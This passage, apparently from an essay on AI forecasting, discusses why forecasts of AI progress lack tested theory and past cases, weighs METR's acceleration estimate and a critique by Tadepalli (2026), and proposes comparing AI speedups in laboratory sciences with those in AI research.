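AI forecasting mainly lacks a well-tested theory that connects what people can observe now with the outcome they want to forecast. Climate scientists can use past warming to judge future warming because the same physical processes produce both. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration comes closest to a similar measurement for AI, since models such as the AI Futures Model assume that AI will speed up its own development. But Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the estimate is evidence only about automating AI research. People with long timelines often accept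 that AI may automate that research but doubt that the resulting systems will quickly match experts in other fields, where collecting data takes time. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments, rather than AI itself, probably explains part of the acceleration.

Forecasters also have very few past cases to test their methods against. Climate scientists can test a model against several ice ages and warm periods, but the world has had only one industrial revolution, and no one has seen AI automate a whole scientific field. The nearest available test would be to measure whether AI speeds up laboratory sciences, such as biology or materials research, as much as it speeds up AI research. If it did, methods that assume a long delay between the two speedups would deserve less weight. If AI research kept accelerating while laboratory work did not, the AI Futures Model and similar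 methods would deserve less weight. The test would not require deciding beforehand whether 5 percent or 35 percent was the more sensible forecast for 2036.
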